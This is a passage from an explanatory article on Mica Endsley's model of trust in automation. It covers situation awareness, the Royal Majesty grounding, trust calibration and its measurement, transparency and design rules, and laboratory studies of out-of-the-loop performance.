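# Endsley's model of trust in automation: transparency, understandability and predictability

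## What situation awareness and trust in automation mean

Endsley's model of trust in automation describes what people need in order to trust a machine as much as it deserves. Mica Endsley is an American researcher in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. She holds that operators can trust an automated system appropriately only if they understand what it is doing and can predict what it will do next. She calls a system that allows this transparent. An operator here is anyone who uses or oversees an automated system and may have to step in, such as a pilot flying on autopilot or a driver whose car steers itself.

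The model grew out of the theory of situation awareness that Endsley published in 1995. She was Chief Scientist of the US Air Force when it published *Autonomous Horizons*, its report on autonomous systems, in 2015. She later chaired the committee that wrote the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a survey of research needs for the Air Force's research laboratory.

### A ship on autopilot

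On June 9, 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston. About 52 minutes later, the cable to its GPS antenna separated. Without satellite data, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading without allowing for wind or current. It chirped for one second and then continuously showed two small codes, "DR" and "SOL", on a screen in the chart room behind the main console. Nobody had programmed the autopilot to recognise the change, so it kept steering by the estimates. Wind and sea pushed the ship slowly westward. The next evening it ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket with 1,509 people on board, about 17 miles from where its officers thought they were. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

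The error went unnoticed for more than 34 hours, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). The officers plotted the ship's position every hour, as the master required, but they took the coordinates from the same GPS receiver. A separate radio-navigation receiver was working and would have exposed the mistake. On the last evening, the chief officer saw a radar echo about where and when he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. He took it for that buoy, but it was probably another one. The second officer, who relieved him, never found the next buoy but told the master that he had seen it, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". He took no action when the lookouts reported red lights, and later blue and white water ahead.

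The NTSB named the officers' overreliance on the automation as part of the probable cause, along with poor training, poor equipment design and the second officer's failure to act on what he was told. The navigation system had worked well for three and a half years.

### Situation awareness and mental models

The officers lacked situation awareness. Endsley's 1988 definition has three parts, which the National Academies number as levels. Level 1 is perceiving the things in one's surroundings within a certain stretch of space and time. Level 2 is "the comprehension of their meaning", and level 3 is "the projection of their status in the near future".

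The officers of the Royal Majesty lacked situation awareness at all three levels. None of them noticed the codes on the GPS screen, although they all knew what the codes meant (level 1). The second officer received the reports of red lights but did not realize that the lights should not have been visible from the traffic lanes (level 2). Because he was wrong about the ship's position, he had no reason to expect a shoal (level 3).

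A mental model is a person's understanding of how a system works, built up through training and experience. It lasts longer than situation awareness, which changes from minute to minute. People use their mental models to interpret what they perceive and predict what will happen next. In *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), Endsley described attention and working memory as the main limits on operators' ability to take in and interpret information, and mental models as one way of coping with these limits.

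A mental model can also mislead, even when it fits every failure a person has seen. The Royal Majesty's officers had seen the GPS signal break up before. Each time, the map on the radar screen jumped about and usually a loud alarm went off, so they had good reason to think that bad GPS data would be obvious. But the alarm compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Once the GPS receiver was also dead reckoning, from the same speed and heading instruments, the two positions agreed and the alarm did not sound.

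### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent "will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual stands to lose by it. This is the standard definition in the field. The agent may be a person or a machine. Someone who risks nothing, or who already knows the outcome, doesn't need trust.

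On this definition, trust is an attitude, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the system indicates or leaving a task to it. Lee and See took the distinction from a general theory in social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action if circumstances allow. Other factors also have an effect at each step, so an operator may trust an automatic controller and still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so is more trouble than it is worth. An operator may also rely on a system without trusting it. The National Academies point out that it can be sensible to leave a task to an AI system that does it worse than a person would, if that frees the person for something more important. A definition widely used in management research instead treats trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another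 party's actions, which is closer to an intention. Lee and See avoided it because workload, self-confidence and situation awareness also affect what people intend and do, and a definition that combines these with trust makes it impossible to separate their effects.

Trustworthiness, by contrast, is how capable the system really is at the task, whatever anyone thinks of it. Trust is calibrated when it matches that capability. An operator who overtrusts the system is liable to misuse it by relying on it in situations it cannot handle. Too little trust is likely to lead to disuse, where the operator turns down help that would have been good. The Royal Majesty is a case of misuse. For disuse, Lee and See cite Shoshana Zuboff's fieldwork on paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. One interviewee was used to judging a boiler by its sound and the colour of its fire, and felt uncomfortable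 away from them.

A single number cannot describe how well trust is calibrated. The ship's officers had a high opinion of the GPS, which was about right on average over three and a half years but wrong for a day and a half. Their trust lacked what Lee and See call temporal specificity, meaning that trust follows changes in a system's capability from moment to moment. Functional specificity is the same quality applied to the parts of a system, as when a driver trusts a car to keep its distance on a motorway but not to handle roadworks.

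The National Academies cite several experiments in which well-calibrated trust alone did not produce superior performance. One explanation is that if a person and a machine tend to fail on the same cases, knowing exactly when to doubt the machine helps little, because the person would get those cases wrong too. A change to a system can therefore raise trust, improve its calibration, or improve the joint performance of person and machine without doing the other two.

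### How researchers measure awareness

Endsley's method for measuring situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, hides the displays and asks the operator questions such as where the other aircraft are, what a reading means and what will happen next. The experimenter can mark the answers right or wrong against the simulator's record. In one flight-simulator study, *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, participants had to turn away from the instruments to answer a total of 38 written questions across six freezes, and their score was the number of correct answers.

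Endsley's *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995) tested in two studies whether the interruptions change what they measure, and found that the freezes did not disturb people's normal behaviour. The method cannot be used in real traffic, which cannot be frozen, and it covers only what the experimenter thought to ask about. Some researchers therefore ask questions while the task is running, but *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, found SAGAT more sensitive than these real-time questions and better at predicting performance. The same review cautions that the evidence for SAGAT's validity comes from a narrow set of reviews whose independence is questionable. It also reports a criticism that selecting results by statistical significance can make the link with performance look stronger than it is. This criticism is a reason for some caution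 about Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis, in which 47 studies showed situation awareness predicting performance, according to the National Academies.

Self-ratings are cheaper. The best known is SART, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, which people usually fill in after a task, as the participants did in *Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants*. They rate how well they understood the situation, how much attention it demanded and how much attention they had to give. The basic score is

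understanding − (demand − supply).

Self-ratings have a weakness, because people cannot report what they failed to notice. The officers of the Royal Majesty, for example, would presumably have rated their understanding highly an hour before the grounding. The gap between rated and measured awareness recurs in accident reports and among drivers of automated cars. The formula also creates a problem for research on automation, because a machine that takes over work lowers the demand on attention, which raises the score even if the operator understands no more than before.

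*Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* treats performance-based measures as doubtful evidence of situation awareness, because a well-informed operator can still choose badly and a poorly informed one can succeed by luck.

### How researchers measure trust

Because trust is an attitude, most researchers measure it with questionnaires. Kohn and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, reviewed these questionnaires and criticized popular scales that may be flawed, home-made scales that nobody has validated, and the use of single scores for something that has several parts and changes over time. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), an entry in a George Mason University catalogue of questionnaires, rates one such scale at 62% and says that its final questions do not capture trust as its own authors define it. Another scale in the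 catalogue, listed as *Trust in Automation* (2025), is rated 46%, and the paper behind it never defines trust. Researchers who reword or drop items can also easily undo a sound questionnaire's validation, a problem that the *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) of one widely used scale addresses.

The National Academies note that after a highly reliable system fails, trust scores can split into two clusters, so the average describes hardly anyone. Some evidence also suggests that distrust is a separate attitude, not merely the low end of trust. A general disposition to trust machines is a poor predictor of who will catch their errors. In an experiment that Lee and See recount, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected more of its failures (53.4%) than low scorers did (18.7%).

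The alternative to asking people about their trust is to observe how often they switch the automation on, how often they check it, and whether they follow its advice. This captures behaviour that people may not report accurately, but it doesn't show whether, for example, an operator rarely checks the automation because they trust it or because they are busy.

When a system's advice can be marked right or wrong, researchers can also compute two rates. The hit rate is the share of correct advice that people accept, and the correct rejection rate is the share of wrong advice that they reject. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. Someone who accepts them all has a hit rate of 100% and a correct rejection rate of zero. If a warning about errors then makes this person reject 30% of the recommendations at random, the correct rejection rate rises to 30%, but the hit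 rate drops to 70%. The person trusts the system less but is no better at telling good advice from bad. If accepting wrong advice or rejecting correct advice always leads to a wrong decision, the number of right decisions falls from 80 to 62. Researchers who report only one of the two rates can therefore mistake a general loss of trust for better judgment.

This pair of measures is useful only when someone knows the right answers and the system gives enough wrong advice to count. A correct rejection rate means very little for a system that fails once in three and a half years, so experimenters make their machines fail far more often than most real ones do. In a 2023 survey of trust calibration studies, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller concluded that the way researchers measure calibration often limits what their results can show.

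### The first studies of trust in machines

The engineer Thomas Sheridan suggested in the 1970s that trust might govern how people deal with automation, as it does how they deal with one another. Experimental work began in earnest with Bonnie Muir in the 1980s and with John Lee and Neville Moray in the early 1990s. They studied process control using simplified simulations of industrial plants. Lee and Moray's participants ran a pasteurisation plant for a bonus, and could control it by hand or leave it to automatic controllers that sometimes failed. The experimenters could then compare how much people said they trusted the automation with how much they relied on it. Lee and Moray found that reliance also depended on self-confidence, as operators tended to hand over control when they trusted the machine more than they trusted themselves. Trust closely followed changes in the machine's capability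 in some people but hardly changed in others.

Later experimenters used the same kind of plant to test whether trust in a machine differs from trust in a person. In a 2000 study described by Lee and See, Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan let participants delegate a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator but was actually the same controller. Trust was more closely tied to the decision to delegate when participants thought they were dealing with a machine. It is uncertain how far such findings apply to working crews, whose trust draws on long experience and shared reputation that laboratory participants lack. In one comparison, pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did.

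Early researchers also studied what trust is based on. Muir expected it to develop as it does between romantic partners, first from predictable behaviour, then from dependability and finally from faith. Muir and Moray later found the opposite order in operators who had read a description of what the automation was for. Their trust was based first on faith and last on predictability. Lee and Moray proposed three bases of trust that need not develop in any particular order: performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Endsley's account centres on predictability, which falls under performance, and understandability, which falls under process.

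## Endsley's theory of what operators' trust depends on

Endsley treats understandability and predictability as two parts of transparency. In a 2003 design textbook, she, Bolte and Jones defined transparency as "the understandability and predictability of the system", and the National Academies adopted this definition in 2022. People also call an AI system transparent when its developer publishes the data, the algorithm or an account of how the organisation behind it works. The National Academies set these meanings aside because they were interested in what helps the person overseeing the system. On Endsley's definition, transparency depends on that person as well as on the machine, because one pilot may easily follow and anticipate an autopilot mode that baffles another.

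Endsley's 2017 review, *From Here to Autonomy*, includes trust in a model of how people oversee automation. The model also covers the problem of operators who are out of the loop, who notice trouble late and take over slowly because the automation has been doing the work. In *The National Academies Board on Human System Integration (BOHSI) Panel* (2019), Warden, Carayon and colleagues summarised the review's argument that a transparent system lets people form an accurate mental model, from which they can tell what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next.

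Endsley has used "transparency" in different senses. The slides for a talk by Endsley (2018), *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, list transparency (why is the system doing this?), understandability (what is it doing?) and predictability (what will it do next?) as separate items. In 2003, transparency consisted of understandability and predictability, but in the slides it covers only the reasons for the system's actions. An experimenter who adds reasons to a display therefore changes transparency in the 2018 sense but understandability in the 2003 sense. Endsley (2019), in *Explainable and Transparent AI*, returned to the broader sense and put understandability and predictability first in a list of goals for transparent interfaces. The broader sense is more useful because operators want reasons mainly to help them follow and anticipate the system.

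### The factors that affect trust

The fullest list of factors is in the US Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), which came out under Endsley's name as Chief Scientist. It has three groups:

- System factors: how valid and reliable the system is, how reliable the operator thinks it is, how recently it failed, how understandable and predictable it is, its timeliness and its integrity.
- Individual factors: how well operators think they could do the task themselves, their general willingness to trust, and other personal characteristics.
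- Situational factors: time pressure, workload, the effort involved, and other tasks that need attention.

Understandability and predictability are two of about fifteen factors in the list. The 2018 slides have much the same list but omit timeliness and integrity. Neither version weights the factors, so the theory does not predict, for example, how much an operator will trust a system that is very reliable but hard to understand.

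*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) gives rough estimates of how strongly groups of factors affect trust. In 16 studies that reported correlations, characteristics of the automation correlated with trust at 0.41 and characteristics of the person at only 0.16. In 30 studies that yielded pairwise comparisons, the two groups had nearly equal effects (0.53 and 0.49 on a standardised scale). There were too few results on the environment to estimate its effect, so the meta-analysis provides no support for the situational part of Endsley's list. These estimates concern what raises or lowers trust, and the same factors may not make trust more accurate.

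Earlier experiments say more about individual entries. Take the recency of failure. Lee and Moray found that trust falls after a fault and then recovers gradually, and that a first-order differential equation describes the pattern well. On such an equation, if a passing fault lowers trust by an amount *d*, the loss that remains after time *t* is

*d* × e^(−*t*/τ),

where τ, the time constant, is larger for operators whose trust changes slowly. An operator with a large τ goes on distrusting a machine for some time after its repair. The time-series model accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variation in how much operators relied on the automation, according to Lee and See.

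The same review has some of the best evidence that trust depends on predictability. In simulated plants, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant error. Operators' trust could grow despite a systematic fault once they had learned to compensate for it, and people who knew about a fault in advance still relied on the faulty automation. Similarly, someone who knows that a thermometer always reads ten degrees too high can subtract ten. Predictability can therefore raise trust in a machine without making the machine any better, and the higher trust may be justified.

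Individual factors can change the effect of the same failure. When a navigation aid made mistakes, trust and reliance fell further among drivers in a familiar city than among those in an unfamiliar one, who had less confidence in their own sense of direction. In another experiment, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated aid modelled on their own behaviour, although it performed exactly as well as they did.

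### Informed trust

The US Air Force wanted its operators to have informed trust, meaning they should judge correctly when to use automation, how much of the work to give it, and when to step in. An operator with informed trust can tell how much confidence the system deserves, whether it is working properly, whether it is getting good data, whether it is in the kind of situation its designers programmed it to handle, and whether its actions will meet the operational goals. Endsley listed much the same questions on a slide headed "Informed Trust Requires SA" (situation awareness), but split the question about confidence into general confidence and confidence in the present situation.

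The officers of the Royal Majesty would have been right to trust their navigation system in general, but wrong to trust its data and to assume that its designers had prepared it for the situation.

An invented example shows how much an average can hide. Suppose a system detects obstacles for a vehicle. In clear weather, which makes up 90% of its use, it is right 98% of the time. In fog, the other 10%, it is right 70% of the time. Overall it is right

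0.90 × 98% + 0.10 × 70% = 95.2%

of the time. An operator who knows only this average and trusts the system accordingly will overtrust it in fog by about 25 percentage points, and undertrust it in clear weather by about 3. Of the 48 errors in every 1,000 cases, 30 happen in fog. An operator who can predict that fog causes trouble can separate the two conditions and hold a different level of trust in each.

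Whether informed trust improves performance depends on what the operator can do instead of relying on the system. If the operator working alone is right 85% of the time in fog, taking over there raises the number of correct decisions per 1,000 from 952 to 967. Someone who knows only the average would compare 95.2% with 85% and leave the system on. But if the operator is right only 60% of the time in fog, leaving the system on is still the better choice. Informed trust is then more accurate but changes no decision, unless the operator can also slow down or stop.

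Understandability helps an operator anticipate failures in new conditions. An operator can learn from experience alone that the system does badly in fog, but one who also knows the reason, say that the camera needs contrast, can expect trouble in smoke or blowing dust without having seen the system fail in either.

The Air Force's report lists four considerations besides trust that affect whether people use automation: whether the operator can check the system's performance in real time, how bad the consequences of an error would be, how badly the operator needs the system's abilities, and whether the system is a good partner. A good partner is easy to interact with, understandable and predictable. Understandability and predictability therefore encourage use in two ways, by affecting trust and by making the system easier to work with. An experimenter who sees people use an understandable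 system more often can't conclude that they trust it more.

### Display transparency and explainability

Display transparency is the National Academies' term for a system's ability to give operators a real-time understanding of its actions, as part of their situation awareness. Explainability is the ability to account for the logic or reasoning behind an action or recommendation, usually after the event. In the fog example, a screen showing that the camera image has lost contrast and that confidence is low provides display transparency. A report the next morning on why the system missed a cyclist is an explanation.

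The National Academies expect display transparency and explanations to help in different ways. When time is short, operators have to decide from the display, and explanations mainly improve the mental model they bring to later situations. When operators have time to read, for instance before approving a recommended plan, an explanation can influence the decision itself.

In her statement to the 2019 panel, included in Warden and colleagues' paper, Endsley is more critical of explanations. She describes them as generally incomplete, too late for real-time use, and often both vague and overly complex. Automated explanations go back to the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, such as the medical program MYCIN, which could print out the chain of rules behind a conclusion. The National Academies report that these printouts improved both trust and people's insight into the reasoning. However,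 a full trace is often more than anyone wants to know, and may use terms the reader does not understand. Endsley wants the interface to show continuously what the system is doing and why, what it will do next, and whether it can handle present and upcoming conditions.

Some researchers doubt that operators could use all this information. According to the National Academies, Christopher Miller argues that people in demanding military settings are too busy to evaluate an AI system while it works, so they would have to learn about it beforehand, in training and briefings, or afterwards, in debriefings. Endsley replies that if a system keeps changing, what its operators learned in training will become out of date. The National Academies did not settle the question and called for research on different kinds of operation. Miller's objection seems strongest for the system's reasons, which take time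 to read and judge, and weakest for simple facts such as which mode is on.

### What operators need to know

Endsley's *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (2023) divides the information that a person and an AI system need to share into taskwork, agent and teamwork awareness. Roughly, taskwork awareness concerns the job and its surroundings, agent awareness concerns the AI system itself, and teamwork awareness concerns how the two divide and coordinate the work. The items on the US Air Force and National Academies lists fit into these categories approximately as follows.

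| | Perceiving (level 1) | Understanding (level 2) | Projecting (level 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taskwork | Current goals; whether the data are valid; which data the system is using | Effects of the work on the goals and the environment | Likely outcomes of planned actions |
| Agent | Status and mode | Reasons for its behaviour; its confidence; its ability to do its tasks | What it will do next; whether it can handle upcoming conditions |
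| Teamwork | Who has which task; progress on each | How each party's work affects the other's | Strategies and plans for the shared work |

The Air Force's list covers the system's reliance on its operator as well as the operator's trust in the system. An autonomous system may need to estimate whether its operator is overloaded, distracted or even unconscious, and therefore how far to depend on that person. The two can also have different information, since the machine may take in sensor readings that the operator never sees and interpret them through a different model. The Air Force therefore wanted them to share interpretations and projections as well as raw data. For example, a pilot may be trying to abort a landing while the automation is trying to complete it, even though both have the same altitude reading.

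An automated system needs more than one number to convey its confidence. Endsley and Jones, in a 2012 model that the National Academies describe, distinguish four kinds of uncertainty. For example, an automated car in fog may have a poor camera image (data uncertainty), and a dark shape ahead could be a pedestrian or a post (comprehension uncertainty). If it is a pedestrian, that person may or may not step into the road (projection uncertainty). Braking may or may not prevent a collision (decision uncertainty). A driver told only that the system is "70% confident" would not know which of these the number refers to, or whether a better look at the road would help.

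Nobody has yet established which of these items are useful enough to display. The National Academies found that transparency studies varied widely in the information they presented, and called for research on which information is most valuable in real time. The table is therefore better as a checklist for designers than as a display specification.

### The design rules of 2015

The US Air Force turned the theory into fifteen design rules, several of which are meant to reduce how much the operator has to understand. Under these rules, designers should improve the ordinary display before adding automation, then automate only where necessary and at the lowest level that meets the need. They should also keep the number of modes small, since a system follows slightly different rules in each one, and use the same terms, layout and logic throughout.

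Other rules call for the interface to show the automation's goals and assumptions, its current and projected actions, and how much confidence its data and algorithms deserve. The current mode should be conspicuous, because pilots who mistake it also misjudge what the aircraft will do next. The system should also monitor its own health, including whether its data are out of date and whether conditions have violated a design assumption.

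Other rules are meant to keep the operator active. Operators should normally decide when to switch automation on, and designers should avoid letting them queue up long sequences of tasks, which leaves them more out of the loop. Decision aids should preferably criticise a plan the operator has already made, because advice given before the decision can bias it, and bad advice does a good deal of harm. Training should cover situations outside the system's limits, so that operators learn to recognise how the system behaves as it approaches those limits.

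The Air Force also warned against making automation look human. Lifelike avatars, facial expressions, gestures and glib conversational interfaces can lead people to overestimate what a system can do. When the system then falls short, trust drops and is hard to regain. The warning applies only to surface features. Under another rule, designers should make the system break down problems in roughly the way people do, so that operators can follow it, and the report recommends natural language as a way of giving the system context.

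The research that Lee and See reviewed gives some support to this warning. One group of researchers had proposed building computers that converse like people because the social cues would induce trust. Lee and See thought this could create false expectations, and advised designers to evaluate any human-like feature carefully. They also suggested that, because people trust a blurred image less than a sharp one, a designer might vary how synthetic a voice sounds to show how reliable its information is.

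Following these rules may reduce a system's capability. The Air Force noted that a system of simple logical rules can be slow and brittle but is easy to explain, while a neural network may be fast and adaptive but offer little explanation, and it asked designers to make the trade-off explicitly. Lee and See similarly distinguished trustworthy automation, which performs well, from trustable automation, which people can trust appropriately. They suggested that a simpler, less capable machine may sometimes be the better choice if good results depend on operators knowing when to rely on it. They raised this as a research question and did not estimate how often it would be true.

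### Other models of trust

Lee and See's model is built on performance, process and purpose. Purpose, which for Lee and See includes whether people are using the system as intended, is not a separate item among Endsley's system factors, although one of the five questions about informed trust comes close to it. Lee and See's model also describes how the three bases interact, which Endsley's list does not. Operators who see a machine perform well may infer that its mechanism is sound, and operators who know what it is for may infer how well it will perform. Trust tends to be stable when it rests on several bases but is fragile when it rests on only one, and contradictions between the bases damage it.

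A larger difference is that Endsley's questions suggest an operator who examines the evidence and reaches a judgment, while Lee and See treat this analytic process as only one of three. People also judge by analogy, using reputation, rules or the category to which something belongs, and they respond emotionally. Emotion influences reasoning more than the reverse. In one study, a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, and an informal one made it seem less so. In another, pilots were more inclined to follow a system's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. If Lee and See are right, a display could give operators correct answers to all of Endsley's questions and still produce misplaced trust because of how it looks.

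Hoff and Bashir (2015), in *Trust in Automation*, reviewed 127 studies from 101 papers to find out where differences in trust come from. They described three layers: dispositional trust, which is a person's general tendency to trust automation; situational trust, which varies with the circumstances; and learned trust, which comes from experience. These roughly match Endsley's individual, situational and system factors, except that learned trust is a property of the person, while system factors are mostly properties of the machine. Two people may learn different things from the same machine, for example if only one was on duty when it failed. Endsley allows for this by including the operator's own estimate of reliability, but classes it as a system factor.

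The model closest to Endsley's comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) adapted her three levels of situation awareness into three levels of information that an interface can provide about an "agent", such as an unmanned vehicle. Level 1 is the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. Level 2 is its reasoning and the constraints it considers. Level 3 is its projection of what will happen, including the likelihood of success and any uncertainty.

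Chen and colleagues' levels do not correspond exactly to Endsley's. They place an agent's proposed action at level 1, whereas the Air Force's list places plans and projected actions under projection, which is level 3. In Endsley's account, comprehension builds on perception, and projection builds on both. Chen and colleagues' levels are not cumulative in this way, so an operator in a hurry can sometimes make a good decision about a system knowing only its proposed action and the predicted outcome, without knowing the reasoning behind the action.

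Chen and colleagues state that transparency need not increase trust. If an interface reveals that a system is unreliable, people should trust it less. The aim is for operators to accept the system's suggestions when they are right and override them when they are wrong. The model also covers cases where an operator rightly rejects a bad suggestion but replaces it with another bad choice. Chen and colleagues class this as an error, although the operator's trust may have been well placed. They also expect extra information to increase workload, and propose that the machine calculate the chances of success so that the operator doesn't have to.

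Robert Hoffman, another member of the 2019 panel, rejected some of the terms that these models share. In a statement that Warden and colleagues include, he objected to "calibration" because it implies that trust is a single state that should settle at some point on a scale. In his view, people hold a changing mixture of justified and unjustified trust and mistrust in a machine's various functions. This is a good objection to a single trust score, but a weaker one to informed trust, which already differs by task and situation. He also thought "transparency" was a misleading metaphor, because something transparent cannot be seen, and preferred "apparency".

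### Whether understanding must come before trust

In Endsley's theory, informed trust depends on understanding and prediction. This does not hold for every kind of trust, because people readily trust things they do not understand. In a survey of more than 1,400 people, the credibility of websites depended heavily on features such as fast responses, a physical address and photographs of the organisation. Muir and Moray's operators likewise based their trust on faith at first, before they had much experience of how the automation behaved.

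For Lee and See, trust is useful largely because it guides reliance when a system is too complex for anyone to understand completely, and when no procedure covers the situation. In these cases, trust can substitute for understanding. Their definition also requires an uncertain outcome, so trust matters only when there is some unpredictability.

Operators sometimes have to rely on a system before they can see how it behaves, and trust is one reason they do so. They can watch a system that highlights targets on a screen without relying on it, but they can see how an automatic pump controller behaves only by letting it control the pump. In Zuboff's study of workers adapting to new technology, trust depended first on trial and error, then on understanding how the technology worked, and finally on a leap of faith. Training can move some of the trial and error into a simulator, but the operator's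 first real use of the machine still involves some trust beyond what experience has justified.

Informed trust is harder to obtain without understanding, but an operator can also base it on a system's past performance or on checking its results. An operator with good records of how a system performs in each kind of weather can know when to rely on it without knowing how it works. Warden and colleagues mention successful systems whose algorithms are opaque but which provide enough context for users to judge the quality of a solution for themselves. For example, a nurse can check a computer-generated rota for clashes without knowing how the program produced it. Records are of little use in new conditions, however, and checking takes time that a pilot or driver may not have.

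Endsley disagrees with Lee and See less than it first appears, because they have different amounts of understanding in mind. Lee and See say that complete understanding is often impractical, but Endsley asks only that operators understand what the system is doing and why, what it will do next, and where its limits are. Lee and See give designers similar advice. They recommend simplifying algorithms, showing intermediate results in a form that operators can follow, and revealing how past performance depended on the situation. They also tell designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust".

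Of the things Endsley asks for, operators most need knowledge of a system's limits. Lee and See describe a study in which air traffic controllers' trust in a decision aid became more appropriate after they were trained about the situations that affect its reliability. In another, pilots who knew that a display predicting aircraft positions was not completely reliable divided their attention sensibly between its predictions and the raw data. The operators in these studies did not need to know how the algorithm worked. Sometimes operators have to learn the limits well in advance. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system takes control at the last possible instant, flies the aircraft clear and then returns control to the pilot, who has no time to ask any of the five questions during the manoeuvre.

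## Laboratory experiments on how automation lowers awareness

Informed trust requires situation awareness, but people who oversee an automated system often have less of it than people who do the work themselves. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society in 2000, Endsley gave three causes: changes in the feedback operators get, failures of vigilance together with complacency, and a shift from active to passive processing of information. Operators may also lose their manual skills, which makes it harder for them to take over even when they know what has gone wrong.

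### Three causes of lost awareness

Automating a task usually changes what the operator sees, hears and feels. Designers may remove readings they think the operator no longer needs, or fail to replace a cue that nobody had thought of as information, such as the feel of the controls. The automation can also mask a fault. For example, an autopilot that corrects for a weakening engine may keep the pilots from noticing the problem until it can no longer compensate.

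Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens, and it declines over a long watch. Complacency is watching less because the machine has always worked. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, associate complacency mainly with highly reliable systems, in which people easily place a great deal of confidence. Watching less may be reasonable, since people often automate a task so that they can do something else. Monitoring can be boring without being restful, and in research that Endsley cited in 2000, people who were only monitoring rated their workload as high.

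Passive processing can lower awareness even when an operator is alert and has all the information. Controlling a process directly requires the operator to plan, choose between options and carry out the choice. According to the review *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, monitoring only requires scanning the readings and comparing them with what they should be. The review likens the resulting detachment to daydreaming. Similarly, in memory experiments, people remember words they produced themselves better than words they only read.

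### The oversight model and the automation conundrum

Endsley's 2017 human-autonomy system oversight model connects these causes to trust and design. In the model, whether an operator steps in successfully depends on situation awareness, which depends on attention, engagement and the interface. Trust and competing tasks affect how much attention the operator gives the automation. The division of work affects how engaged and busy the operator is. The interface, including its transparency, affects how much the operator learns from looking at it.

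Operators need awareness to judge how far to trust a system, but the more they trust it, the less they look at it. This happens even when years of good service justify the trust, as on the Royal Majesty. Transparency is only a partial remedy because, as the National Academies point out, it helps only once the operator is paying attention to the system. People are most likely to miss events that are rare, unexpected, inconspicuous and away from where they are looking.

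Endsley's automation conundrum is that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable and robust that automation is, the less likely its operators are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when needed. Adding automation can mean automating more functions, automating them for longer, leaving longer sequences of tasks to the machine, or giving it more of the decisions. Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in "Ironies of Automation" in 1983. In *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), a press release about Endsley's review, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society said that complacency, excessive trust and boredom all get worse as automation improves.

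The conundrum predicts that operators become less aware as the machine does more, and also as it fails less often. Most of the experiments below test only the first prediction. The model does not quantify either effect, so it cannot predict how steeply awareness will fall, or whether a more reliable machine will make up for a less attentive operator.

### Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment

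Endsley and Kiris tested the mechanism in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Students made navigation decisions for a car journey, some with help from an expert system. The five levels of control ranged from the students deciding everything themselves to the system deciding and acting alone. At the levels in between, the system recommended options, acted if the student agreed, or acted unless the student objected. The experimenters then made the system fail, so the students had to decide for themselves.

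Students who had worked with the automation took longer to decide after the failure, and the delay was longest under full automation. Awareness was also lower under automation, but only at level 2. Students who had used the automation perceived the basic facts about as well as those who had worked by hand, but understood less of what the facts meant for the task. Workload ratings did not differ between levels of control.

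Endsley and Kiris concluded that passive processing was the most likely cause. The displays were the same in every condition, so poor feedback could not explain the difference, and students who had stopped watching should have known fewer of the basic facts. This argument by elimination relies on finding no difference in knowledge of those facts (level 1), which can easily happen in a small experiment even if a difference exists. Complacency and lapses in vigilance also had little time to develop in such a short task. If the conclusion is right, designers cannot restore full awareness just by showing operators everything they would have seen while doing the job themselves.

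### Intermediate levels of automation

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) divides a task into four functions: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. It defines ten levels of automation by assigning each function to the person, the computer or both. Endsley and Kaber noted that researchers had traditionally treated a task as belonging either to the person or to the machine.

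| Level | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
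| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Kaber and Endsley tested all ten levels on 30 students. Coloured boxes of various sizes moved at different speeds towards the centre of a screen, and the students earned points for eliminating boxes and lost points for any that reached the centre. They could not eliminate every box, so they needed a strategy. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times at random, leaving the student in manual control for a minute. In the other two, the experimenters froze the simulation three times to ask SAGAT questions.

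When the automation was working, students processed the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, where the computer helped carry out choices they had made themselves. They processed fewer when the computer also helped generate options. The fewest boxes reached the centre at levels 7 and 8.

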